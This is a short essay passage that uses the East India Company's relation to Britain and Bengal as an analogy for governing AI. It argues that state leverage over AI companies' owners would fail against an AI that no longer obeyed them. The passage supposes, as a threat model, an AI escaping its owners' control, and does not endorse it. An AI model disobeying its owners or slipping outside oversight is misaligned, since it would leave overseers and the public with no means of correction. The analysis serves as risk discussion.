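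Britain could control the Company because its directors lived in London, under Parliament's laws, and it needed a charter from the state. Bengal had no such hold over it. Governments today have a hold like Britain's over the people who own AI companies. That would be much less use against an AI that no longer obeyed its owners, since it would have no directors to arrest and no charter to lose, and everyone would then be in Bengal's position. Even when the Crown took over from the Company, Dalrymple writes, the exploitation of India went on much as before.
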